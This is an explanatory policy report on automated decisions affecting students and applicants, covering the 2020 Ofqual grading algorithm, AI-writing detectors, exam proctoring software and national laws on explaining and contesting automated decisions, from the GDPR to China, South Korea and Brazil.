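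As a simplified example of how the model worked, suppose a school enters 20 students for chemistry. Over the previous three years, 10 per cent of its chemistry students got an A, 30 per cent a B, 30 per cent a C, 20 per cent a D, 5 per cent an E and 5 per cent a U (a fail). If this year's students did about as well in their earlier exams as their predecessors, the top two in the ranking get an A, the next six a B, and so on down to the twentieth, who fails even if the teacher predicted a D. Nobody gets an A*, however good the best student is, because nobody at the school got one in those three years.

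The model was unreliable for small classes. Where the average entry across that year and earlier ones was five or fewer, students got their teachers' grades, and between five and 15 the exam boards combined teachers' grades with the model's. This helped private schools, which have more small classes. According to figures in Ofqual's *Summer 2020 results analysis* (2020), about 8 per cent of private schools' A-level entries were in small groups, compared with 0.6 per cent at sixth-form colleges. Under the model, the share of grades at A or above rose by 5.4 percentage points in private schools and by 0.2 points at sixth-form colleges.

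Of 718,276 A-level grades, the model lowered 39.1 per cent, or about 281,000, and raised 2.2 per cent. About two thirds of students had at least one grade lowered. Schools Week's *A-level results 2020* (2020) reported that the share of grades at C or above fell by 10.42 percentage points for the poorest pupils and 8.34 points for the best-off. Ofqual's *Annex Q* (2020) reports that the pattern was reversed at A and A*, and Ofqual found no evidence of bias. These figures can't show whether the model was biased, because they would look the same if teachers had been especially generous to poorer pupils close to a C.

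Ofqual had tested the model on 2019 data. In 51 of 55 A-level subjects, the model put more than 90 per cent of students within one grade of their real result. Accuracy to within one grade is a weak standard for someone whose university place depends on an exact grade.

### Why appeals couldn't repair the grades

Ministers limited appeals before Ofqual had chosen a model. According to the education department's statement to the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2025), they asked in their formal direction of 31 March for appeals to check the data and the process but not to overturn teachers' judgement of individuals. Students couldn't appeal themselves. A school could appeal if, for example, an exam board had used the wrong data, but it couldn't get a grade or a ranking changed without showing an error.

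An appeal could therefore deal with false data or a faulty calculation, but not with a rule that didn't fit the person. Ofqual knew that its rules would not fit some students. Its *Standardisation of grades in general qualifications in summer 2020* discusses extremely able students at schools with more average intakes. In late July a researcher at Cambridge Assessment, an exam organisation, estimated that one exam board alone might have between 400 and 4,000 candidates with unfair grades. Ofqual's board reluctantly accepted that it had no valid way to correct these grades before results day, and left them to the appeals process. Ofqual added a ground of appeal, but the school had to show that its whole 2020 group differed substantially from earlier ones, so one brilliant student in an ordinary class would seldom be enough.

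Wider grounds for appeal would also have been difficult to apply, because nobody had sat the exam and the main evidence about a student was the teacher's opinion, which Ofqual had introduced the model to correct. If a panel accepted that opinion for one student, it would have had no good reason to reject it for the other 281,000 lowered grades.

On 11 August, when Scotland restored its teachers' grades, the government told Ofqual that students should be able to use a higher mock exam result instead. Ofqual objected that schools set and marked mocks in different ways, that some teachers marked them harshly to motivate students, and that some students had no mock result at all. The government announced the plan that night anyway. Students got their results on 13 August, and on 17 August Ofqual announced that everyone would receive the higher of the teacher's grade and the model's.

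Ofqual's *An evaluation of centre assessment grades from summer 2020* states that the standardisation process "did not command public confidence". Before results day, Ofqual's chair had complained privately of backing away from "a valid and fair algorithm" because the public wouldn't accept one. The BBC reported that Boris Johnson, the prime minister at the time, told the inquiry in October 2025 that the algorithm hadn't worked. The chair had a point about national results, which the model kept close to those of earlier years. But a grade is supposed to describe an individual student, and in a large class the model used no information about individuals except their rank.

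The reversal was unfair to other people. The share of grades at A or above was 12.9 percentage points higher than in 2019, and students with strict teachers got lower grades than equally good students with generous ones.

Ofqual explained the model in public three weeks before results day and held back only the exact formulas, so that nobody could work out their grades early. Secrecy was therefore not the main fault. It was less clear who had made the decisions. The ICO, Britain's data protection regulator, reported at the time that Ofqual denied any automated decision-making, on the grounds that teachers and exam board staff were involved. In a large class, however, the teacher's part ended once they had ranked the students. Under the ICO's current draft guidance, involvement would hardly count if it ended before the result appeared and carried no power to change it.

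### One flagged student in six

An AI-writing detector is software that estimates whether a language model wrote a text. Universities use the estimate to decide whom to investigate, and sometimes treat it as evidence of guilt.

Suppose students hand in 1,000 essays, of which a machine wrote 100. A detector catches 90 of those and wrongly flags 2 per cent of the other 900, which is 18, so it flags 108 essays in total. The vendor can truthfully advertise a false-positive rate of 2 per cent, which is the chance that the detector flags an honest student, but the chance that a flagged student is innocent is 18 in 108, or one in six.

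The second figure also depends on how common cheating is. If a machine wrote only 20 of the 1,000 essays, the same detector would catch 18 and wrongly flag about 20, so more than half of the flagged students would be innocent. A university doesn't know how many of its students cheat, so it can't work out how likely it is that a flagged student cheated.

An average can also hide a difference between groups. Suppose 200 of the 900 honest students write in a second language, and the detector wrongly flags 12 of them and 6 of the other 700. The overall rate is still 2 per cent, but the second-language writers make up two thirds of the wrongly flagged students and less than a quarter of the honest ones.

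British universities usually decide misconduct cases on the balance of probability, which means guilt only has to be more likely than not. In the original example, a flag alone would meet that standard, since five in six flagged students are guilty. A university that wants to punish fewer innocent people therefore needs other evidence. Suppose it asks for notes and drafts, which 80 per cent of honest students can produce and 10 per cent of cheats can fake. If it punishes only the flagged students who produce none, it punishes 81 cheats and about 4 honest students, so roughly one in 24 of those punished is innocent.

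### Measured error rates

*Catching the wrong students* (Aformeziem, 2026) argues that British universities should stop using AI-text detectors as their main evidence of misconduct. The article cites a 2023 Stanford study in which seven detectors wrongly flagged an average of over 61 per cent of essays by non-native English speakers, but almost none by native speakers. It also cites a test on 805 samples in which detectors recognised only 39.5 per cent of unmodified AI text and some flagged half of the human texts.

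Those results are old, and some detectors have improved a great deal. In *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection* (2025), Brian Jabarian and Alex Imas found that the best commercial detector they tested made almost no errors of either kind, while an open-source one was far worse. They mostly used texts such as news articles, reviews and extracts from novels, so the result may not hold for coursework by second-language students. Still, the claim that detectors don't work is now too broad. In the example above, a false-positive rate of 0.1 per cent would mean that about one flagged student in 100 was innocent.

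People can also be good at detecting AI-generated text. Jenna Russell and colleagues asked five people who frequently used language models for writing to judge 300 articles, and their majority vote was wrong about only one (*People Who Frequently Use ChatGPT for Writing Tasks Are Accurate and Robust Detectors of AI-Generated Text*, 2025). People who seldom used language models did much worse. Universities don't normally choose panel members for this experience, though perhaps they should.

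Even a perfect detector wouldn't show that a student had broken a rule, because the student may have used a grammar program that the course allowed, or that they believed it allowed. The detector only analyses the text, so the panel has to decide what the student was permitted to do.

Some universities have stopped using AI detectors. Y94's *University wrongly accused students of AI cheating using flawed AI detection software* (2025) reported that Australian Catholic University recorded nearly 6,000 alleged misconduct cases in 2024, about 90 per cent of them involving AI. The university called these figures substantially overstated, but said it had dismissed about a quarter of all referrals after investigation. These dismissals don't measure the detector's errors, since staff may also dismiss a true accusation they can't prove. One nursing student's transcript was marked "results withheld"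 for six months. The university dropped Turnitin's detector in March 2025, and Aformeziem reports that Waterloo in Canada and Curtin in Australia have since done the same.

### Rulings on accusations

The Office of the Independent Adjudicator (OIA) handles student complaints in England and Wales. According to its *Casework note*, the university has the burden of proving misconduct. The university should give the student all relevant evidence, including the detector's report, and weigh the report against other information. It should also consider whether its assumptions are biased against the writing style of disabled students or those writing in a second language.

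Six cases that the OIA published in July 2025 show how universities fell short of this. In the OIA's *AI and academic misconduct* (2025), an international student told examiners that they had used Google to find synonyms. The panel treated this as an admission of using AI to translate and paraphrase. It hadn't asked for drafts, although the university's procedures required it to, and hadn't considered whether Turnitin's detector was less reliable for non-native speakers. The OIA told the university to reconsider the accusation but let a separate finding of collusion stand, a detail that Aformeziem's account leaves out.

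Another student, who is autistic, had already been cleared once after the same software flagged an earlier essay. This time the panel did read the essay and compare it with the student's other work, but it didn't show the student all of that work or properly consider their planning notes. The OIA upheld the complaint, and the university then found no misconduct. The OIA also upheld a complaint from an international student who had used Grammarly, a writing assistant, and had an oral examination long after handing in the work. Aformeziem adds that this student hadn't seen the evidence beforehand.

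A postgraduate's essay contained references to works that didn't exist. Such references are better evidence than a detector's score, because anyone can check whether the works exist. But the student supplied the correct sources and earlier versions of the essay, and the university didn't explain why it found these unconvincing. It agreed to reconsider after the OIA raised the problem.

The OIA rejected the remaining two complaints. In one case, the student had admitted using AI without declaring it. In the other, an MBA student had used a detector to argue that AI had written part of the feedback on their dissertation. Relying on a detector score raises the same problem for a student as for a university.

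The Office of the Independent Adjudicator (OIA) mostly examines whether the university acted fairly, and sends faulty decisions back to the university. Its cases can't show how many accusations are false, because few accused students take a complaint to it. *System under strain highlighted*, the OIA's summary of its 2025 report, notes that its AI-related casework had not grown rapidly.

Courts have also looked for evidence beyond a detection score. In *Harris v. Adams* (2024), a federal judge in Massachusetts refused to order a high school to change a student's grade. Turnitin had flagged the student's history project, but the teacher had also found citations to nonexistent books and an editing history far shorter than those of classmates.

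Honest students lose out if universities drop detectors and others cheat unnoticed. Aformeziem recommends oral examinations and staged submissions, and concedes that these take more staff time. Talking to each of the 1,000 students for 15 minutes would take 250 hours, while talking only to the 108 flagged students would take 27. A university can reasonably use a good detector to choose whom to talk to, if it also talks to some randomly chosen unflagged students. The conversation is then not in itself an accusation, and the university learns how often its detector is wrong.

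### Cameras in exams and corridors

Remote exam supervision software watches students through their webcams and flags behaviour that might be cheating, such as looking away from the screen. It can miss most cheating and can also flag the wrong people. In *On the Efficacy of Online Proctoring Using Proctorio* (2021), Laura Bergmans and colleagues had 30 students sit an exam and asked six of them to cheat. The software flagged none of the six. In *Racial, Skin Tone, and Sex Disparities in Automated Proctoring Software* (2022), Deborah Yoder-Himes and colleagues studied 357 students at an American university and found that supervision software flagged those with darker skin more often.

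Robin Pocornie, a Black student at the Vrije Universiteit in Amsterdam, complained that exam-monitoring software had trouble detecting her face, so she had to sit exams with a lamp shining on it. In December 2022 the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights, the country's equality body, held that she had presented enough evidence to presume discrimination, so the university had to prove that there had been none. The university submitted data from the exams, and in October 2023 the institute concluded that the software hadn't disadvantaged her because of her race. But it ruled that the university had discriminated against her by failing to examine her complaint carefully.

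Pocornie lost on the main point, but the procedure was sound. She couldn't have obtained the exam data herself, and shifting the burden of proof to the university made it produce them. If the university had investigated properly when she first complained, it might have settled the matter two years earlier.

School security cameras leave much less time to correct a mistake. In Baltimore County in October 2025, software mistook a bag of chips for a gun, and police handcuffed a 16-year-old. According to the principal's letter to families, the district's security staff had already reviewed the alert and cancelled it, but the principal still reported it to the school's police officer, who called for support. The reviewers reached the right answer, but their decision didn't stop the principal or the police from acting on the alert.

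The Federation of American Scientists recommends that states prohibit or strictly limit schools' use of systems that label objects as weapons, and that trained staff review every output from any system that is allowed. A ban would give up the chance of an early warning, but guns are so rare in schools that nearly all alerts will be false even if the software is accurate, and a later appeal is no use to a student whom police have already held at gunpoint. At a minimum, nobody should call the police until the reviewers have confirmed the alert.

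### Which educational uses the new laws cover

Annex III of the EU's AI Act lists four educational uses of AI as high-risk:

- deciding on access or admission to an institution, or assigning people to one
- evaluating learning outcomes, including to steer a student's learning
- assessing what level of education someone should receive or can access
- monitoring students and detecting prohibited behaviour during tests

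The EU AI Act's list of high-risk systems clearly includes software that supervises exams, but it may not include detectors that check essays written at home, because an essay isn't obviously a test. The duties for listed systems don't begin until December 2027. However, the Act has banned AI that infers emotions in education since February 2025, except for medical or safety reasons, so software that flags a student for looking nervous could already be illegal.

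The table compares this list with the American rules that take effect in January 2027. California's rules apply only to commercial institutions, and only when no human is really involved.

| | AI Act | California | Colorado |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ranking applicants | High-risk | Covered, with an exception for assessing ability | Covered if the ranking materially influences admission |
| Marking | High-risk | Covered if the mark decides a credential | Covered if the mark materially influences an educational opportunity |
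| Detecting AI writing | Unclear | Covered if it leads to suspension or expulsion | Same test as for marking |
| Supervising exams | High-risk | Same as for detecting AI writing | Same test as for marking |

A business that qualifies for California's exception does not have to offer applicants an opt-out or an appeal. Zweifel-Keegan explains that the state's separate right of access covers the system's output and how the business used it. A rejected applicant could therefore learn what the output was but have no right under these rules to dispute it.

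Whether a system assesses ability depends on what its developer trained it to predict. From 2013 to 2020 the computer science department at the University of Texas at Austin used a program called GRADE to score doctoral applicants. Austin Waters and Risto Miikkulainen, who built it, reported in *GRADE* (2014) that it cut the number of full reviews by 71 per cent. But they had trained it on the admissions committee's past decisions, so it predicted whom the committee would admit, not who would do well. A commercial college that uses such a program shouldn't be able to rely on the exception.

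The Colorado General Assembly excluded "classroom personalization", routine scheduling and similar uses from its Act, but only while the use doesn't materially influence someone's selection for, or access to, an opportunity. A mathematics program that gives each pupil harder or easier exercises counts as personalisation. If the school later limits its advanced class to pupils who reached level 8, the program's levels determine who gets in, and the Act should apply. The school may not notice the change, because the software stays the same. The AI Act avoids this problem by covering systems that evaluate learning in order to steer it.

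### Correcting a record and appealing a judgement

Colorado's concession to institutions covered by FERPA, the student records law, may be wider than it seems. One clause accepts their existing procedures only if these offer correction and, where applicable, reconsideration. But the next clause says an institution need not create a separate process if it already has a correction "or" human review process to comply with FERPA. A college could therefore argue that a procedure for correcting records is enough.

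Under FERPA, students can ask a school to amend a record that is inaccurate or misleading. If the school refuses, they can have a hearing, and if they lose, they can add a statement to the file. This procedure suits a scholarship applicant whose attendance figure is wrong, but it is of little use against a judgement. In *Tarka v. Cunningham* (1990), a case about a University of Texas student, the courts held that FERPA lets students challenge whether a school recorded a grade correctly, but not whether they deserved it.

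If a language model gives an essay 40 out of 100 and the college records 40, the record is accurate. A record that a detector rated a text 85 per cent likely to be machine-written is also accurate, even if the student wrote every word. Colorado's right to correction doesn't cover scores or predictions either, so a student who disputes one needs someone to reconsider it, which a records office may not do.

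Colleges can object that a right to dispute every mark would overwhelm them, and that courts have good reason to leave academic judgement to academics. In England and Wales, the law bars the student ombudsman, the OIA, from reviewing academic judgement. But when a program has marked an essay and nobody has read it, there is no expert opinion for a court or an ombudsman to defer to.

Errors in automated marking can also affect many students at once. In 2025, teachers in Lowell, Massachusetts, noticed that marks on the state's school tests didn't fit the quality of the essays. The contractor then found that its AI system had wrongly marked about 1,400 essays across the state, NBC Boston reported. A request to correct a student's record would not have exposed these errors, because finding them required someone to read the essays.

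The Council of Europe's *Transparency and Accountability*, a page on AI in education, lists correction as one of several remedies, alongside explanation, reply and reinstatement. It also says teachers should be able to evaluate and override a system's recommendations. For a disputed mark, this would mean a qualified person reads the essay before seeing the program's mark and can change that mark. If the mark can go down as well as up, students will have less reason to appeal merely in the hope of a few extra points.

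## How national, international and professional rules compare

The table shows the main rule in each of nine jurisdictions in early December 2026, including three that take effect within a month.

| | Trigger | Notice | Explanation | Right to contest | Human review | Enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU (GDPR) | Solely automated, significant effect | Yes, with the logic | On request | Yes | On request | Regulators and courts |
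| UK (2025 Act) | No meaningful human involvement, significant effect | Yes | Yes | Yes | On request | Regulator and courts |
| California (January 2027) | Output substantially replaces human decision-making | Before use | On request | Opt-out or appeal, with exceptions | Through the appeal | Privacy agency and attorney general |
| Colorado (January 2027) | Output materially influences the decision | Short and general | Within 30 days of a refusal | Correction and reconsideration | If commercially reasonable | Attorney general only |
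| Canada (federal departments) | System makes or helps make an administrative decision | In most cases | Yes, fuller at higher impact levels | Through existing appeal routes | Human decides at the two highest levels | Treasury Board |
| Australia (10 December 2026) | Program makes a significant decision or contributes substantially and directly | In the privacy policy | No | No specific right | No specific right | Privacy regulator |
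| China | Automated decision with a major influence | General notice about data use | On request | Right to refuse, then to sue | Implied by the refusal | Regulators and courts |
| South Korea | Fully automated | Published criteria and procedures | On request | Request for review; refusal in some cases | After a valid refusal | Privacy regulator |
| Brazil | Solely automated, affects the person's interests | No specific duty | Criteria and procedures, on request | Request for review | Not required | Data protection authority and courts |

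The Canadian row leaves out Quebec, which has its own law on solely automated decisions. That law lets people put their case to an employee who can review the decision.

Australia has no general AI law, but Australians can still appeal against government decisions in the ordinary way. *What is ADM?* (2025), a guide by the law firm HSF Kramer, reports that the government's National AI Plan relies on existing laws and voluntary guidance. The guidance includes ten principles from September 2024, one of which recommends a process for people to challenge the use or results of AI, but no regulator can enforce it.

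### China's right to refuse

Article 24 of China's Personal Information Protection Law has applied since November 2021. In Creemers and Webster's (2021) translation, *Personal Information Protection Law of the People’s Republic of China*, the article requires organisations to make automated decisions transparent and their results fair, and forbids them to charge people unreasonably different prices. If a decision has a "major influence" on someone's rights and interests, that person can demand an explanation and can refuse to let the organisation decide solely by automated means.

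The law covers any computer program that assesses someone's habits, finances, health or other status and makes a decision, so it would probably cover the scholarship formula. The word "solely" appears only in the right to refuse, so an applicant might get an explanation even if an officer had some part in the decision. The GDPR doesn't generally guarantee an explanation in that case.

The right to refuse is harder to use. Article 24 doesn't state whether a refusal cancels a decision the organisation has already taken, or who must then decide and by when. Niu and Chen (2024), in *Perfection of the Rights Confrontation Mechanism of Automatic Decision-making*, criticise the provision for vague concepts and missing procedural remedies. They also read "major influence" as a substantial negative effect on a person's rights and duties. On that reading, a university could argue that refusing a scholarship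 has no such effect because nobody has a right to one, although Article 24 also mentions interests.

The Chinese law's enforcement provisions look strong on paper. Under Article 50, an organisation that rejects a person's request must give its reasons, and the person can sue. An organisation that causes harm must pay compensation unless it proves that it wasn't at fault. For serious violations, regulators can impose fines of up to 50 million yuan or 5 per cent of annual revenue. Organisations must also assess the impact of automated decision-making in advance and keep the report for at least three years. The law applies to state bodies too, but when they break it, a superior body or the regulator orders a correction and disciplines the officials responsible. A Chinese agency that ran a scheme like Robodebt would therefore answer mainly to other parts of the government.

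Svetlichnaya's comparative review, *Approaches adopted to the "right to contest" AI decisions* (2025), concludes that China lacks an explicit mechanism for contesting AI decisions. That fairly describes the statute, but people do challenge such decisions in Chinese courts. China IP Law Update's *Early Jurisprudence from Beijing on the Intersection of Artificial Intelligence, Copyright* translates a case summary that the Beijing Internet Court released in September 2025. In that case, a platform's detector had classified a 200-word post by a user named Tang as undeclared AI text. The platform hid the post, banned Tang for a day and rejected Tang's appeal.

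The court accepted that users should normally produce drafts or similar evidence that they wrote a text themselves. But Tang had written the post on the spot, so there were no drafts. Because the platform controlled the detector and judged its results, it had to explain them. It submitted the algorithm's official filing, which didn't show why it had flagged this post. Its human reviewers had looked for strongly human emotion in the text, a standard the court found unscientific. The court ordered the platform to restore the post and delete the record of the violation.

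Tang won for breach of contract, not under Article 24, and the decision doesn't bind other courts. But it resembles the approach of the student ombudsman in England and Wales, who expects a university to prove misconduct with more than a detector's score.

### South Korea's two laws

South Korea added Article 37-2 to its Personal Information Protection Act in 2023, effective March 2024. Chambers' *Concretizing Rights of Data Subjects in the AI Era* explains that people can ask for an explanation or review of any fully automated decision, but can refuse the decision only if it significantly affects their rights or duties. After a valid refusal, the organisation must generally stop applying the decision or have a person decide again. According to the legal directory Legal 500, organisations must also publish their criteria and procedures where people can easily find them.

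According to Ius Laboris, an alliance of employment law firms, the article covers a "final decision" that a system makes without substantive human involvement. The law would probably still apply if an officer signed the list of scholarship refusals without reading it. But a credit agency's score might not count as a final decision if a bank makes the decision afterwards. The applicant in the SCHUFA case might therefore have had a weaker claim in South Korea.

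The right to refuse has large exceptions. The text in Prighter's *Rights of Data Subjects for Automated Decision* excludes decisions based on consent, a legal requirement or a contract, which are three of the law's grounds for using personal data. A private university could remove the right by including a valid consent clause in its application form, though the applicant could still ask for an explanation and a review. This article of the law also excludes automatic decisions that government agencies make under Korea's general administrative law, so it might not help people affected by a Korean scheme like Robodebt.

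South Korea's broader law on AI, the AI Basic Act, took effect on 22 January 2026. Yoo (2026) reported in *South Korea becomes second after EU to fully implement comprehensive AI law* that it came with detailed decrees and a grace period of at least a year. Developers and deployers of "high-impact" AI must provide for human oversight and explain results as far as is technically feasible. This category includes systems for hiring, lending and assessing pupils, though not university students. The Act gives affected people no separate right to contest a decision.

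During the grace period, the government will generally not investigate or fine anyone. The International Trade Administration, a US agency, lists exceptions for serious social harm, such as loss of life or human-rights violations. An ordinary case of a wrongly refused loan is unlikely to qualify. The rules may also change. Chambers' *Recent Regulatory Trends in AI Industry* reports that the ministry planned a task force from February 2026 to consider revisions. For now, the older privacy law is more useful to a Korean who wants to challenge a decision.

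### Brazil's review without a human

Article 20 of Brazil's General Data Protection Law lets people request a review of decisions based solely on automated processing that affect their interests. These include decisions that profile them as workers, consumers or borrowers. On request, the organisation must give clear information about its criteria and procedures, though it can withhold trade secrets. If it withholds them, the data protection authority may audit the system for discrimination.

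The article doesn't require a human to carry out the review. The 2018 law originally did, but the government deleted the words "by a natural person" before the law took effect. Congress tried to restore human review in 2019, but President Jair Bolsonaro vetoed the clause, arguing that it would make many companies' business models unworkable, especially those of start-ups, and reduce the supply of credit.

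If a Brazilian university refused the scholarship because of the false attendance figure of 50, it could answer a request for review by running the program again. Unless someone corrected the record, the score would again be 66.4. The applicant would first have to use a separate right to correct the data. An automatic review could catch a temporary fault in the program, but it couldn't consider an illness that kept someone out of class.

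An AI bill, number 2338 of 2023, would partly undo the veto. The version that the Senate passed in December 2024 would let people affected by high-risk AI obtain an explanation, contest the result, and have a human review the decision. These rights would also cover recommendations and predictions, so an official's involvement wouldn't automatically remove them. But human review would depend on the context, the risk and the state of the technology, so organisations could dispute whether a case requires it. After the Senate vote, the bill went to the Chamber of Deputies, and it had apparently not become law by late 2026.

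### International texts

International texts mostly address governments, so an applicant usually benefits only if a country puts them into its own law. The OECD, an organisation of mainly rich countries, adopted principles on AI in 2019 and revised them in 2024. Under these principles, people harmed by an AI system should be able to challenge its output and should have plain information about the factors and logic behind it. The principles aren't legally binding and don't require a human to hear the challenge.

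UNESCO's Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence, which its member states adopted in 2021, is more specific. People should know when AI has informed a decision and be able to learn the reasons for it. They should also be able to write to a designated member of staff who can review and correct the decision. This would suit the scholarship applicant, even if an officer had read the file. But the recommendation isn't binding either, so a university breaks no law by failing to designate such a person.

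The Council of Europe's Framework Convention on AI, which opened for signature in September 2024, is a treaty that binds the countries that join it. Svetlichnaya traces how governments weakened its wording during the negotiations. An early draft would have guaranteed "an effective possibility of contesting" the use of a system or its decisions. Article 14 of the final text instead requires effective remedies for human-rights violations. People must have enough information to contest decisions "made or substantially informed by" AI, and a way to complain to the authorities. Article 14 may therefore be of little use to someone whose human rights aren't at stake.

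A country must ratify the convention, not just sign it, to be bound by it. The convention takes effect only after five ratifications, at least three of them by Council of Europe members. The signatories Svetlichnaya listed in 2025 included the EU, the UK, the United States, Canada and Japan, but not Australia, Brazil, China or South Korea.

Convention 108+ updates the Council of Europe's 1981 data protection treaty. It would protect people from significant, solely automated decisions made without considering their views. This is weaker than the GDPR's protection, which includes the right to human intervention and to contest the decision. But people could also ask for the reasoning behind any data processing whose results an organisation applies to them, whether or not a human took part. The update needs 38 ratifications to take effect and was still short of that in 2025.

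The Council of Europe's most generous text on the subject is a non-binding recommendation from 2020. It calls for an opportunity to be heard, a thorough review and the possibility of a non-automated decision. Under the recommendation, contesting a decision should be affordable, and people should not be able to waive their right to do so. Governments seem more willing to promise such protections when courts cannot enforce them.

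### Principles for professionals and officials

In 2022, the Association for Computing Machinery's policy council issued nine principles for responsible algorithmic systems. The council wants regulators to encourage ways for people and groups to question results and seek redress. It says managers should keep records of data, models and decisions so that auditors can investigate suspected harm. It also says an organisation should answer for its algorithm's decisions even if it can't explain in detail how the algorithm reached them. These principles are separate from the association's code of ethics, and they don't give anyone outside the profession a right to a review.

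The European Law Institute is an independent body of legal scholars and practitioners. Its *Guiding Principles for Automated Decision-Making in the EU* (Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell, 2022) sets out twelve non-binding principles for organisations that use automated systems.

Principle 8 calls for a human alternative wherever people would otherwise have to exercise their rights through an automated process. One of the paper's examples is a platform that closes an artist's account and deletes their work if its system detects more than two infringements in a week. Without an account, the artist can't use the complaints system. People should be able to object to irreversible decisions like this before the organisation carries them out.

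Under Principle 10, an organisation should offer human review of "selected significant decisions" when the affected person asks for it. For example, a driver whom a platform dismisses for completing fewer than five rides in a week could tell a reviewer about a broken phone or a period of leave. But unless the law already requires a review, the organisation chooses which decisions qualify, so a university could exclude decisions about scholarships.

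Two British frameworks give civil servants stricter instructions than the law does. The UK Government's *Ethics, Transparency and Accountability Framework for Automated Decision-Making* tells officials to assume that a minister must agree to every significant automated decision, which in practice means approving the process that makes the decisions. It also says that people should have simple ways to challenge a decision or ask for a human, and that an accountable officer should answer their questions in real time. The government last updated the framework in November 2023, and the text still describes the version of Article 22 that Parliament has since replaced.

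The UK Government's *Data and AI Ethics Framework*, updated in December 2025, instructs public servants to let people contest incorrect outcomes and obtain redress. It also says they should avoid fully automated decisions that could significantly affect people, and have a person make the final decision. The 2025 Act, by contrast, allows most such decisions if the organisation provides safeguards. A department that automates its refusals could therefore comply with the Act but depart from the government's advice. An applicant could complain about this, but the framework doesn't create a right to a human decision.

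In their *Principles for the Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the Information and Privacy Commissioner of Ontario and the Ontario Human Rights Commission recommend that people have at least a right of review for automated decisions that don't involve high risk. For high-risk decisions that can materially affect their well-being, people should be able to opt out and have a human decide. California also has both remedies, but a business there can generally offer an appeal instead of the opt-out. Ontario's approach is better for applicants because the remedy depends on what they stand to lose.

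These principles aren't law, but the commissions "strongly encourage" public institutions to adopt them and will use them to assess whether an institution has met its existing privacy and human-rights duties. A public body therefore has more reason to follow them than to follow the computing association's principles, which no regulator will use to judge it.

### Shared words and different rights

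The risk-based AI laws of the EU, Colorado and South Korea looked much weaker as a group by December 2026. Colorado had repealed its 2024 law before it took effect, the EU had postponed the AI Act's main duties for high-risk systems, and South Korea had suspended most enforcement of its Act. Commentators, however, often describe national rules as converging. Eichen's *A Window into South Korea's AI Basic Act*, for example, places the Korean Act in an international turn towards risk-based regulation, following the EU and Colorado laws.

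Definitions of AI have converged more than people's rights have. Ontario's commissions use a definition consistent with the OECD's, and the EU's is very similar. In all three, an AI system "infers" its output from the input it receives, so they may not cover a simple formula like the scholarship's. However, Ontario's principles also list automated decision-making systems among the things they cover.

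Consent can affect similar rights in opposite ways. Suppose the university gets each applicant's valid, explicit consent to a fully automated scholarship decision. In the EU, that consent makes the decision lawful and gives the applicant the right to human intervention and to contest the result. In South Korea, the same consent removes the right to refuse the decision. In China, the right to refuse in Article 24 has no exception for consent.

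The meaning of "review" also varies between laws. Brazil allows the program that made a decision to review it, whereas Colorado requires a trained person who considers the available primary evidence. But Colorado requires a review only if it is commercially reasonable, and Brazil has no such condition. People in Brazil are therefore more certain to get a review, but it may be much less useful.

The EU's new consumer credit directive shows that weaker wording can still give people a broader right. Svetlichnaya points out that the European Commission proposed a right to "contest" an automated credit assessment, and that legislators changed this to a right to "request a review". The directive's rules, which began to apply in November 2026, cover assessments that merely involve automated processing of personal data, and they include a right to human intervention. A borrower can therefore ask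 for a review even if a bank employee made the final decision, whereas the GDPR alone would usually give that borrower no right to contest it.

The texts also place duties on different parties. Suppose a university officer reads a scholarship application but relies heavily on a score from a machine-learning model. The Council of Europe's AI convention could cover this decision because AI "substantially informed" it, while Article 22 of the GDPR might not. But the convention places its duties on states, so the applicant couldn't use it to demand a review from the university unless national law allowed it.

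Even "affected person" has more than one meaning. The European Law Institute uses the term both for someone a system makes a decision about and for someone who relies on a ranking. If a travel site ranks hotels unfairly, the guest who chooses from the list is an affected person, while the hotel at the bottom is a "third party". Most of the laws in the table focus on the person a decision is about, so they would do little for a guest who picked a poor hotel because of a bad ranking.

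The institute's second principle is that an automated decision shouldn't lose its legal effect merely because it is automated. The GDPR starts from almost the opposite position, prohibiting significant, solely automated decisions unless an exception applies. The two can coexist because the institute allows legislators to make exceptions to its principle. But they lead to different results where no specific law covers a decision, and a company planning a new system would much prefer the institute's principle.

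Penalties vary even more than the wording of the rules. Clyde & Co's *Lessons from Hamburg Commissioner for Data Protection and Freedom of Information’s €492,000 Fine* (2025) discusses a financial company that automatically refused credit card applications from customers with good credit and didn't properly explain the refusals when the customers asked. The Dutch fine against Uber was more than 1,600 times as large. South Korea's AI Basic Act also requires explanations, but a company that gave equally poor ones this year would probably have received advice instead of a fine.

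The rules therefore converge in their vocabulary and, to some extent, in their aims. Almost every text accepts that people should learn about automated decisions and have some way to object. This agreement is useful to legislators who want a model to adapt, but much less useful to an applicant who needs to know whether a human will look at the attendance register.

### One rule or many

Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell describes the EU's rules as scattered, partial and unharmonised, with separate provisions for personal data, online platforms and gig work. A single law for all automated decisions would close the gaps. California's rules may not cover a decision about a scholarship because scholarships aren't on the state's list of significant decisions. Australia's disclosure duty probably does cover it, since it isn't limited to such a list. Few applicants could work out which rules apply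 to them without a lawyer.

Uniform rules would also cost less to follow. A company that sells one scoring program to banks, landlords and universities could write a single set of instructions for notices and reviews. The technology industry makes this argument against differing American state laws. It usually wants a narrow uniform rule, but a broad one would bring the same saving.

The case for sector rules is that a fair procedure in one field may be useless in another. A procedure that takes a month may be acceptable for correcting a credit assessment, but it is too slow for a pupil whom the police are holding because of a false gun alert. Borrowers can check a credit record against a bank statement, but the English students of 2020 had no exam papers to support an appeal. Regulators who know a field can also write more precise rules, such as the American requirement that a lender give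 its principal reasons for refusing credit.

Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell also accepts this argument and considers one-size-fits-all rules "unfeasible and unadvisable". The paper compares a firm that uses an algorithm to recruit staff with a business school that uses one to assign classrooms. The recruitment system needs regular human oversight because it learns from past hiring and may repeat old biases. The school only has to check the timetable occasionally and have someone available if two classes end up in the same room.

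Sector rules can give people weaker rights in one respect and stronger ones in another. According to Baker McKenzie's *Artificial Intelligence, Profiling and Automated Decision Making*, a separate credit law in South Korea takes precedence over Article 37-2 when a company assesses borrowers automatically. The credit law gives borrowers no right to refuse the assessment, but they can submit information in their favour, have mistakes corrected and ask for a new calculation. These rights help someone with a wrong debt on file more than a right to refuse would, though someone whom the model misjudges despite correct data might be better off under Article 37-2.

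China combines general rules with rules for particular uses. The State Administration for Market Regulation's *Security requirements for automated decision making based on personal information* (2025) is a recommended national standard that took effect in October 2025. It sets general requirements on matters such as human intervention and individual rights, and special ones for education and job opportunities, credit and insurance, welfare, and employment. This structure is sensible, though the standard isn't legally binding.

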